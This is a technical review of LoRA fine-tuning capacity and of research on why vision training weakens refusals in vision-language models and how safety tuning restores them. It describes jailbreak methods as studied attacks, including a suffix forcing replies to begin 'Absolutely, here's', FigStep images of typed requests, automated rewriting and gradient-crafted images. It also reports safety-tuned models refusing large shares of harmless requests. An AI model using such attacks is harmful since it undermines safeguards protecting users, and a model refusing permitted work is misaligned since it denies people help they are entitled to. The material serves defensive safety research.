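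*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only if it has stored them. On a tiny model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter and were still improving when training stopped. The estimate of 2 bits is therefore reasonable for LoRA too.

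Thinking Machines also found that adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward matrices, even when both had about 0.25 billion parameters (rank 256 for attention and rank 128 for feed-forward). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward adapters did not improve results further. The researchers suggest that the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how the model learns. In the 7B example, the feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the layer weights. Tan and colleagues found that feed-forward adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B also stored more information, at 2.27 bits per parameter compared with 0.53 for attention adapters of about the same size.

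Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In a test with 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap in loss widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank did not close it. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem is easy to avoid.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and the researchers suspect that runs of up to about 100 steps need a factor closer to 15. They had no theoretical explanation. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that the factor depends on LoRA's setup. When they started with B random and A at zero and used a constant multiplier of 1, the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning were nearly the same in most of their models.

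### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on math problems, rewarding correct answers, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

They again explain this by the amount of information available to learn. In supervised training, the model learns from every token of the target answer. Here it learns only whether a whole answer was right, which is about 1 bit per attempt. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. The argument applies to methods that learn from a single reward at the end of each answer, and other methods might extract more information.

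Tan and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on three-digit addition. At the same accuracy, the model trained with supervised learning stored about three times as much information about its training examples as the model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. When they planted random two-digit secrets in the data, the supervised model stored 92% of the secret bits and the GRPO model stored none.

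Attempts to repeat the rank-1 result have had mixed outcomes. Hugging Face followed Thinking Machines' recipe on SmolLM3-3B, and the average reward over 500 steps matched full fine-tuning. kalomaze found rank 1 sufficient for sorting names alphabetically, though full fine-tuning was slightly ahead. But on reordering shuffled sentences, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps, and the gaps were even larger on mathematics. The low-rank adapters might have had enough capacity to catch up but learned more slowly, since they were still improving and kalomaze did not tune the learning rate for each rank.

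### The case against, and the dispute over forgetting

Biderman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about LoRA a year before Thinking Machines published its results. They searched for the best learning rate for each method, then trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. One set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and the other used instruction datasets of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

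After full fine-tuning on raw code, the model solved 26.3% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test. With LoRA at rank 256, it solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had achieved with a fifth of the data. The two studies agree that LoRA falls short here, since billions of tokens exceed the capacity of any of these adapters.

The results on instruction data fit the capacity estimate less well. After four passes through the code examples, LoRA solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, while the best result for full fine-tuning was 49.7%. A rank-64 adapter for this model has 160 million parameters, which should store about 320 million bits, over four times the amount needed for the 73 million tokens, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. On mathematics, rank 64 was within two points. Spare capacity therefore seems necessary but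 not sufficient for LoRA to match full fine-tuning, at least when the measure is working programs rather than loss.

Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did. After training on code instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and science knowledge, while the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. This would be valuable in safety fine-tuning, which should leave those abilities intact. But the rank-64 model had also learned less about code, and a model that changes less will naturally forget less. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code while forgetting less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better compromise between learning and forgetting.

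Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, dispute that LoRA has any such advantage. Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the learning rate at which it learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang also tested other rates and found that full fine-tuning, too, learns less and forgets less at a lower rate. In their tests on GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff on Llama-2-7B, but they tested that model only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already favoured full fine-tuning, so LoRA's advantage on code at this size has not been refuted. A developer who wants to limit forgetting should still try a lower learning rate before concluding that LoRA's low rank is what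 reduces it.

### Training on a few thousand examples

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) contains the largest comparison near the size of a safety dataset. It covers nine text-only models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets. At rank 64 with adapters on all linear layers, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but its answers were no better. In separate runs of one to eight passes over the data, LoRA scored at least as well on the trained tasks. Both methods damaged the models' general ability to follow instructions by similar amounts, which is further evidence against relying on LoRA to prevent forgetting.

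Rank made little difference in these tests. The average loss per token was 0.006 to 0.010 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats or not at all. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times that for full fine-tuning, compared with ten times in Thinking Machines' tests. One possible reason for the difference is that O'Neill and colleagues lowered the rate gradually during each run, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate at their best LoRA setting, the loss was higher in all six comparisons.

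A wrong learning rate can easily make LoRA look weaker than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs each. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% at learning rates fixed in advance. Cutting both rates to a quarter of their original values raised LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the original gap, and that of full fine-tuning by only 0.2.

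A typical safety dataset meets the capacity condition with room to spare. Suppose it has 3,000 examples with 100-token answers. At 1 bit per token, that is 300,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of the 7B model can hold about 5 million. If the original model gave refusals such low probability that each token carried 10 bits, the total of 3 million would still fit. The developer can satisfy two other conditions by adapting the feed-forward layers and keeping batches small. The learning rate needs the most care, because one pass through 3,000 examples in batches of 16 takes only 188 steps.

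Most of this evidence comes from text-only models. Chen and colleagues included a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, but they used it to study learning rates, not refusals. Two models with nearly equal average loss can also refuse at different rates, because the first few tokens largely decide whether an answer is a refusal. A loss difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token answer. In the extreme case where the whole difference fell on the first token, the probability of opening with a refusal would drop from 90% to 33%.

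## Why does adding vision weaken a language model's safety training?

Developers usually build a vision-language model on a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5, for example, starts from Vicuna. Visual instruction tuning then updates the chat model's weights, and the result often answers harmful requests that the original would have refused. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, with different predictions:

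| Explanation | Text-only requests | Effect of adding an image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data: some of the vision training examples contain harmful answers | Less safe than the chat model, until the developer removes those examples | None in particular |
| Weight drift: learning to use images alters weights that refusals depend on | Less safe than the chat model, even after training on harmless data | None in particular |
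| Representation gap: an image moves the model's internal states away from those that its safety training covered | As safe as before | Less safe, even if the image is blank |

All three explanations can be true of the same model. Harmful data and weight drift weaken its safeguards during training, while the representation gap appears only when a user adds an image.

### The same text before and after vision training

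Zong and colleagues isolated the effect of training by giving the same text prompts, without images, to chat models and to the vision-language models built on them. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 after removing harmful examples from its data. The table gives attack success rates in percent, based on phrase matching. The suffix is an added instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

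| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 |
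| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 |

Every version of LLaVA was less safe on all three tests than the chat model it was built on. The 7B model's over-refusal rate on XSTest also fell from 26% to 8.8%, so it became more willing to answer in general. MiniGPT-v2 answered 19% of the plain AdvBench requests, while the Llama-2 chat model it was built on answered none. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) also reported that visual instruction tuning makes language models easier to jailbreak.

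### Does LoRA absorb harmful examples more readily?

The LoRA versions trained on the original data were less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones, although LoRA changes far fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues conjectured that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data, and so learns more easily from a few harmful examples. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, about one in 2,700, including explicit sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts.

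Removing those samples helped the LoRA version much more than the fully fine-tuned one. On plain AdvBench requests, its rate fell by 4.7 points, compared with 0.7 for full fine-tuning, and the two cleaned 7B models differed by about one request. Across both model sizes and all three tests, LoRA's disadvantage vanished or reversed in four of six comparisons. It narrowed from 4.0 to 2.7 points in the fifth, and only from 4.5 to 4.0 for the 13B model on XSTest.

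This evidence for the conjecture is suggestive but not strong. The original gap on AdvBench is about 20 requests, and one model per condition is too few to tell how much of that gap is variation between training runs. There is also no control that removes 247 random samples. A more direct test would add a known number of harmful examples and train both versions several times, with a tuned learning rate for each.

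There is stronger evidence that cleaning the data is not enough. The 7B model fully fine-tuned on cleaned data answered 22.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, while Vicuna answered 9.5%, a difference of 26 answers out of 200. The 13B model came much closer to its chat model on this test. Llama Guard misses some harmful text, so harmful examples left in the data could still explain part of the remaining loss of safety.

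### Safety loss after training on filtered data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered more thoroughly, removing every example whose text or image a classifier flagged as unsafe. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LLaVA's two-stage recipe and full fine-tuning. The model's average attack success rate on text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests and has most of the weight in the average.

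Adding vision left the model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages unchanged at 51.4%, so the model had not simply become worse at everything. It refused 19.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 68%, so some of the caution it lost had been excessive.

Lee and colleagues report a similar loss of safety with Vicuna-7B, with the score rising from 11.6% to 58.7%. This supports the weight-drift explanation less than it seems to, because their new model may be the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on unfiltered data. The scores they list for the two models are identical.

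To find where the damage occurs, the researchers froze different groups of layers during vision training. Earlier research on text models had linked layers 6 to 14 to recognising harmful requests. Freezing these layers lowered the text-only attack success rate from 58.6% to 41.3%, while freezing the layers before or after them raised it slightly. Changes in the middle layers therefore seem to cause some of the loss of safety, but 41.3% is still about four times the chat model's rate. For requests with images, freezing the middle layers lowered the rate only from 97.3% to 91.5%, since preserving weights that learned to refuse text does not teach a model to refuse images.

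### Merging weights as a remedy

A developer can respond with safety fine-tuning, but this can also make the model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama-2 vision-language model on VLGuard, attack success rates fell below 1% for both text and images. But the model also refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and its average accuracy on three image tests fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Most of that drop came from one test with two-choice questions, on which it scored 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably refusing or ignoring the answer format.

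Their remedy was to average its weights with those of a second model, which they had made by fine-tuning the same vision-language model on conversations about images:

θ = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

Both models started from the same weights θ₀. If Δ_safe and Δ_chat are the changes that each round of fine-tuning made, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + 0.4 Δ_safe + 0.6 Δ_chat

The merged model kept its attack success rates at 0.3% for text and 0.7% for images, and its accuracy recovered to 61.6%. Less than half of the safety update was enough to preserve the refusals, at least with the chat update added. Testing 0.4 Δ_safe alone would show whether the second model contributes anything. These experiments used full fine-tuning. With LoRA, each Δ would be a scaled product BA, so a developer could form the same sum from two adapters.

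The result is promising, but Lee and colleagues chose the 40:60 ratio using the same safety and accuracy measures they used to evaluate it. Merging also worked less well with Vicuna. It reduced over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept attack success near 1%, but image accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before safety fine-tuning. In both cases the safety came from VLGuard, not from the original chat model, so merging limits the side effects of safety fine-tuning but does not recover what vision training erased.

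### What an image does when the weights stay fixed

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and changed only the input. They used 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless image that was not needed to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with their images, 56.9% with a blank image, 5.5% with a caption in place of the image and 1.9% with the text alone. The model could still refuse these requests after vision training, but adding even a blank image stopped it from doing so more than half the time.

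They looked for the cause in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers compute for each token. The state of the last input token is especially important because the model predicts the first word of its answer from it. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, inputs with and without images formed separate clusters. Any change of input moves the hidden states, so the clusters alone prove little. They therefore tried to reverse the shift:

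h_corrected = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_image is the state for the actual input, h_text is the state for the request alone, and h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image. With α = 1, the correction removes the effect of having an image at all and keeps what the actual image adds. Applying it in every layer cut unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, while the score on a helpfulness test fell only from 79.2 to 77.3.

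This correction uses the model's text-only state for the same request, so it may simply copy the refusal from that state. A shared correction, calculated once from the whole dataset, is more convincing. It also worked on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, where it reduced unsafe answers from 21.5% to 6.1%. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu et al., 2025) likewise reports that a different way of aligning images with text extends a model's text safety to images, without any safety training on images.

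### An image can also make a model stricter

If the representation gap always weakened safety, a blank image would make every model refuse less. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. If H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

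separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The separation measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A higher threshold means the model refuses less overall. One of the models was the LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had trained on cleaned data. With text alone, it refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones, which gives a separation of 1.11 and a threshold of 0.25. Adding a blank image lowered the two shares to 29.3% and 4.8%. The threshold rose to 1.10 while the separation stayed at about 1.1, so the model distinguished the requests as well as before but refused less overall.

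Zong and colleagues also released a version with VLGuard mixed into its vision training data. In that version, the blank image had the opposite effect, raising the refusal rate from 87.2% to 95.4% for harmful requests and from 56.8% to 71.9% for harmless ones. Across all 22 settings, the image increased refusals in ten, reduced them in seven, and had no clear effect in five.

These results support the idea that images affect a model by shifting its internal states, but contradict the prediction that the shift always reduces safety. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the average shift caused by a blank image to the model's internal states on text-only requests raised refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random shift of the same size had no clear effect. The two LLaVA models share a design but differ in their training data, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on what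 a model learned to do when an image is present.

### Does the gap persist in current models?

For openly harmful text, the gap is now small in many models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Eight refused more than 90% of harmful requests without an image, and adding a harmful image usually changed the refusal rate by only a few percentage points. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. They concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, a conclusion Zhang and colleagues call incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues selected requests that models consistently refuse as text, so an image could barely raise the refusal rate, whereas many requests in the blank-image study were borderline.

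Both studies compare conditions within a model rather than comparing the model with the chat model it was built from, so they can't show whether vision training still causes a loss of safety like the one in LLaVA. Some newer models learn from images and text together from the start, so they have no earlier chat model to compare with.

Vision-language models remain weak at refusing when the harm is shown only in a picture. Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, and refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. Rates ranged from 62% to 100% when the harmful request was written in the image. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the requests with harmful pictures and 89.2% of the written ones. Safety training on text apparently carries over better to words in an image than to what a picture shows.

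Vision-language models often judge a request to be safe even when they can identify the hazard in the image, so poor perception is not the main reason. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a request was safe given an image, such as a request to cross a road when the image shows a red light. The models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a separate question about the dangerous detail. Information about the hazard was lost between the image tokens and the text tokens after them. Strengthening the attention between the two recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The models gave yes-or-no safety judgments, so the effect on refusals could differ.

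This kind of failure also limits how much removing the representation gap can help. Captions made LLaVA-1.5 much safer, but *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found that they did not help InternVL2.5 or Qwen2.5-VL with everyday risks, because the captions often missed the small visual details that made a request dangerous.

New abilities can also create gaps in safety training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when they were phrased as questions, but only 9.7% when they were phrased as instructions to locate something in the image.

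Adding an image does not always make answers more harmful. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared matched prompts on five models. For requests for assistance, adding an image lowered the share of acceptable answers from 68.9% to 50.3%, but it also lowered the share of harmful answers from 10.7% to 7.5%. When asked "Should I jump in front of this?" with a picture of a train, the open models gave safe but empty replies, although they had responded appropriately when the text mentioned the train. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), stronger models were more alert to risks when given an image of a scene than when given a written description of it.

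## Does safety instruction tuning with LoRA work?

On the standard tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered most harmful requests about images. After supervised safety fine-tuning (also called safety instruction tuning) with LoRA, it refused nearly all of them, and full fine-tuning did no better. The tuned models also refuse more harmless requests, and how many more depends heavily on the other examples in the training data. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with VLGuard.

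### The VLGuard recipe

Zong and colleagues took 2,000 training images from five existing collections. Of these, 900 came from Privacy Alert, a set of Flickr photographs labelled private or public, and 500 came from a collection of hateful memes. The rest were political memes, misleading advertisements, and pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes.

GPT-4V then wrote the text. A single prompt asked it to decide whether each image was harmful. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal that explained the harm. For a harmless image, it wrote one instruction that a model should answer and one that it should refuse, with a suitable reply to each. With 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images, this gives

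977 + 2 × 1,023 = 3,023 instruction-answer pairs

One appendix table swaps the two image counts. Each harmless image appears with both kinds of instruction, so the model has to use the text to decide whether to refuse. A harmful image may come with an instruction that shows no sign of harm. For example, one instruction in the test set only asks what the image is about.

Two thirds of the pairs are refusals, so training on VLGuard alone would push a model strongly towards refusing. Zong and colleagues propose two ways to dilute them:

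- **Post-hoc tuning** starts from a finished vision-language model. The developer trains it on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples, drawn at random from the model's original training data. Refusals then make up about a quarter of the pairs.
- **Mixed tuning** adds VLGuard to the full set of visual instruction data while the developer is still building the model. For LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard is then only 0.3% of the data.

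Post-hoc tuning of LLaVA-1.5 makes three passes over the data in batches of 128, or fewer than 200 gradient steps. The learning rate is 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 20. This is between the best ratios from the text-only studies, about 10 and about 33, so the comparison does not obviously favour either method.

Full fine-tuning of the 7B model took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs, and LoRA took even less. At this scale, LoRA's memory and storage savings matter more than the time it saves.

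### Before and after

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. The first five columns are attack success rates, and the last is the over-refusal rate. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | FigStep | VLGuard, harmful instruction on harmless image | VLGuard, harmful image | AdvBench with suffix | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.40 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
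| Post-hoc, full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 13.08 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| Post-hoc, LoRA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 12.31 | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Mixed, full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.58 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Mixed, LoRA | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 11.15 | 4.0 | 16.4 |

After post-hoc LoRA, the model answered 5 of the 558 harmful instructions paired with harmless images, down from 488. It answered none of the instructions for the 442 harmful images, down from 321. These test items closely resemble the training data, since the images come from the same collections and GPT-4V wrote the text for both. The drop on FigStep is more convincing because other researchers made that test, and its pictures of typed questions look quite different from most of VLGuard.

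LoRA and full fine-tuning give nearly the same results here. In the post-hoc runs, they differ by one answer on harmful images, two on harmful XSTest prompts and nine on harmless ones. With LoRA, the 13B model refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than with full fine-tuning (16.8% against 22.8%) but answered more of the harmful ones (5.5% against 2.0%). LoRA produced less safe models than full fine-tuning when the training data contained a few harmful answers and no safety examples, but this disadvantage disappears once the data include refusals.

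The paper's title describes safety at almost no cost, which is fair for general ability. After post-hoc LoRA, average accuracy on two visual question-answering tests, ScienceQA and VizWiz, rose from 61.4% to 62.8%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 36.5%. But the tuned model refused more harmless requests, rejecting 57 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts (23%), while the original rejected 22 (9%). Vicuna, the chat model it was built on, had refused 26%, so the tuning restored roughly Vicuna's level of caution on harmless prompts along with its refusals of harmful ones.

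MiniGPT-v2 improved less. After post-hoc LoRA, it still answered 12.4% of the instructions for harmful images, down from 87.3%. This training made only one pass over the data, at a twentieth of LLaVA's LoRA learning rate, so the model may have needed more. But after mixed tuning with its standard settings, it still answered a similar share, 10.2%.

### The human evaluation and the limits

Three people compared answers from before and after the tuning on 30 items from each part of the VLGuard test set, without knowing which model had written which. For the post-hoc 7B model, they preferred the new answer in 93% of cases when a harmful instruction came with a harmless image, and in 97% when the image was harmful. On harmless requests they preferred it in 55%, which suggests that its ordinary answers had not become worse. But with 30 items the standard error is roughly nine points, so a moderate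 loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

Stronger attacks still worked fairly often. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the target to answer it. This succeeded in 62% of cases against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% against the post-hoc model and 20% against the mixed model. In another, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute small changes to an image that provoke toxic text. This attack raised the post-hoc model's share of toxic outputs from 15% to 38%, compared with 49% for the original model.

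Zong and colleagues describe their method as an initial layer of safety that sophisticated attacks may still break. They stopped at 2,000 training images because GPT-4V was expensive, and left larger training sets to future work.

### Which parts of the data matter?

The ordinary examples help keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. When Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples raised it to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only instructions from the Alpaca dataset did just as well. Accuracy on the visual tests barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

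The paper presents these as LoRA runs, but the refusal figures for the version with LLaVA examples are identical to the full fine-tuning figures in its main results, so it is unclear which method produced them.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, later repeated the post-hoc recipe with LoRA on four models from the LLaVA family. The models refused between 38% and 57% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained without ordinary examples, and between 12% and 23% when trained with them.

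Wang and colleagues also varied the safety data one part at a time. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are below, in percent, scored by phrase matching. Every tuned version includes 5,000 ordinary examples, except the one marked otherwise.

| Safety data | MM-SafetyBench attack success | FigStep attack success | XSTest harmful answered | XSTest harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
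| VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| VLGuard without its harmless instructions | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 23.2 |
| VLGuard with random harmless images | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 20.8 |
| VLGuard with one fixed refusal sentence | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 29.2 |
| VLGuard, no ordinary examples | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 48.0 |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | 5.6 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 9.6 |

Much of what made VLGuard laborious to build was unnecessary in these tests. The model did about as well with unrelated images, and explaining each refusal made little difference to safety. The one clear exception was the LLaVA model built on Llama 3, which, with random images, still answered 38.4% of the FigStep requests.

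The strangest result is in the last row, where Wang and colleagues took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images and replaced each answer with the same short apology. This safety data contained no harmful requests, yet the model trained on it refused nearly everything in the two image-based attack sets and still answered most harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that visual instruction tuning had taught the model to answer whenever an image is present, without erasing its ability to recognize harm. They think a sufficient share of refusals in the training data removed this tendency to answer.

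This is a good explanation of the image results, but safety content still matters. The model trained on medical refusals answered 18% of the harmful XSTest prompts, about five times as many as the model trained on VLGuard. It also refused 11.6% of a sample of ordinary image instructions, compared with 1.0% for the VLGuard model.

The content of refusals seems to matter most when they are rare. Wang and colleagues also added medical refusals to LLaVA's full instruction data, equal to 5% of that data. After full fine-tuning on this mixture, the model still answered 99.8% of the FigStep requests. In the mixed tuning by Zong and colleagues, the rate fell to zero even though VLGuard, which has more relevant refusals, was only 0.3% of the data.

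Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data, from 100 to 2,000 samples, while keeping the ordinary examples the same. A small number of safety samples was enough to stop the model from answering plain harmful text. Adding more mainly improved its resistance to the suffix that tells it to begin with agreement.

They then trained the model on 500 images, leaving out all the privacy examples, to check whether it would refuse a kind of harm that was missing from this training. It refused every privacy-related harmful image in the test set. This is encouraging, but it is generalisation within a single dataset. The training images came from the same collections as the test images, and GPT-4V had written similar refusals for all of them.

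### Can text-only safety data do the job?

Text-only safety data are much easier to find than safety data with images, but a model tuned on them remained unsafe when given images. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing set of text-only safety instructions and kept the 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The tuned model answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, and with the suffix it answered 8.9%, slightly fewer than after VLGuard. However, it answered 87.0% of the FigStep requests, 56.6% of the requests with harmful images and 85.1% of the harmful instructions on harmless images.

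The 85.1% is surprising because the harmful instruction in those items is ordinary typed text. The training mixture is a likely reason. All its refusals were text-only, and every example with an image came from LLaVA's ordinary data, where the model nearly always answers. Training on this mixture could therefore have reinforced the habit that Wang and colleagues describe.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion about text-only data, using a different training method. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. Their loss has three parts:

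loss = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the usual loss for a harmful answer. The minus sign reverses its effect, so training makes that answer less likely. L_refuse is the loss for a refusal of the same request, and L_keep measures how much the model's predictions on harmless text differ from the original model's.

They applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B using text alone. On two sets of attacks that combine images and text, the attack success rate, as measured with Llama Guard, fell from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on a varied set of image-and-text attacks reached 7.9% and 6.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on FigStep alone helped little, leaving the rates at 61.1% and 38.2%, so training on a narrow set of images can be less effective than training on text alone.

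Two differences could explain why text was enough here but not for Zong and colleagues. Unlearning directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of refusals. The harmless examples here were also text-only, so nothing in the training data linked images with compliance. Supervised fine-tuning using only text for both harmful and harmless examples would help separate the two explanations.

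Even after unlearning, models remain vulnerable to requests written inside images. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same loss to LLaVA-1.5 and two other models. Text-only training cut the attack success rate for harmful images to as little as 0.4%, but up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour came back when the attacker wrote the forbidden request into the picture. FigStep, which also writes the request into the image, defeated the text-only model of Zong and colleagues.

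Balaji and colleagues propose a remedy that uses LoRA's small matrices to estimate which blocks of the model contribute most to transferring unlearning from one kind of input to the other, then concentrates training on those blocks. The method needs a few examples of the other kind to choose the blocks, but does not train on them. They report that the success rate of attacks with written images fell from 19.2% to zero. For supervised fine-tuning, though, it is still safer to include refusals with images.

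### VLGuard on a newer model

Before training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5 answered almost everything, so it had a lot to gain. Newer models have less to gain and can lose more. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on VLGuard as a baseline for their method. These models write out their reasoning before they answer.

On FigStep, the 8B model's safety score rose from 84 to 97 out of 100. But the share of harmless MOSSBench requests the model refused also rose, from 21% to 95%, and its average score on five general tests fell from 78.0 to 16.9. The 4B model did just as badly. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to the models no longer following the required answer format and overfitting to the safety data.

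This does not show that the LoRA recipe fails on newer models, because Rong and colleagues used full fine-tuning and do not mention adding ordinary examples. Without such examples, VLGuard had already caused heavy over-refusal in LLaVA. VLGuard's answers also contain no reasoning, so they are a poor match for a model that has learned to reason before answering. A developer using VLGuard on such a model would at least need to add ordinary examples in the model's own format.

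### When the answer is a location

Many recent models can also point at things in an image by returning the coordinates of a spot or a box, which researchers call visual grounding. A robot or a program that clicks on a screen may act on these coordinates without anyone reading them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, tested whether refusals carry over to this kind of output.

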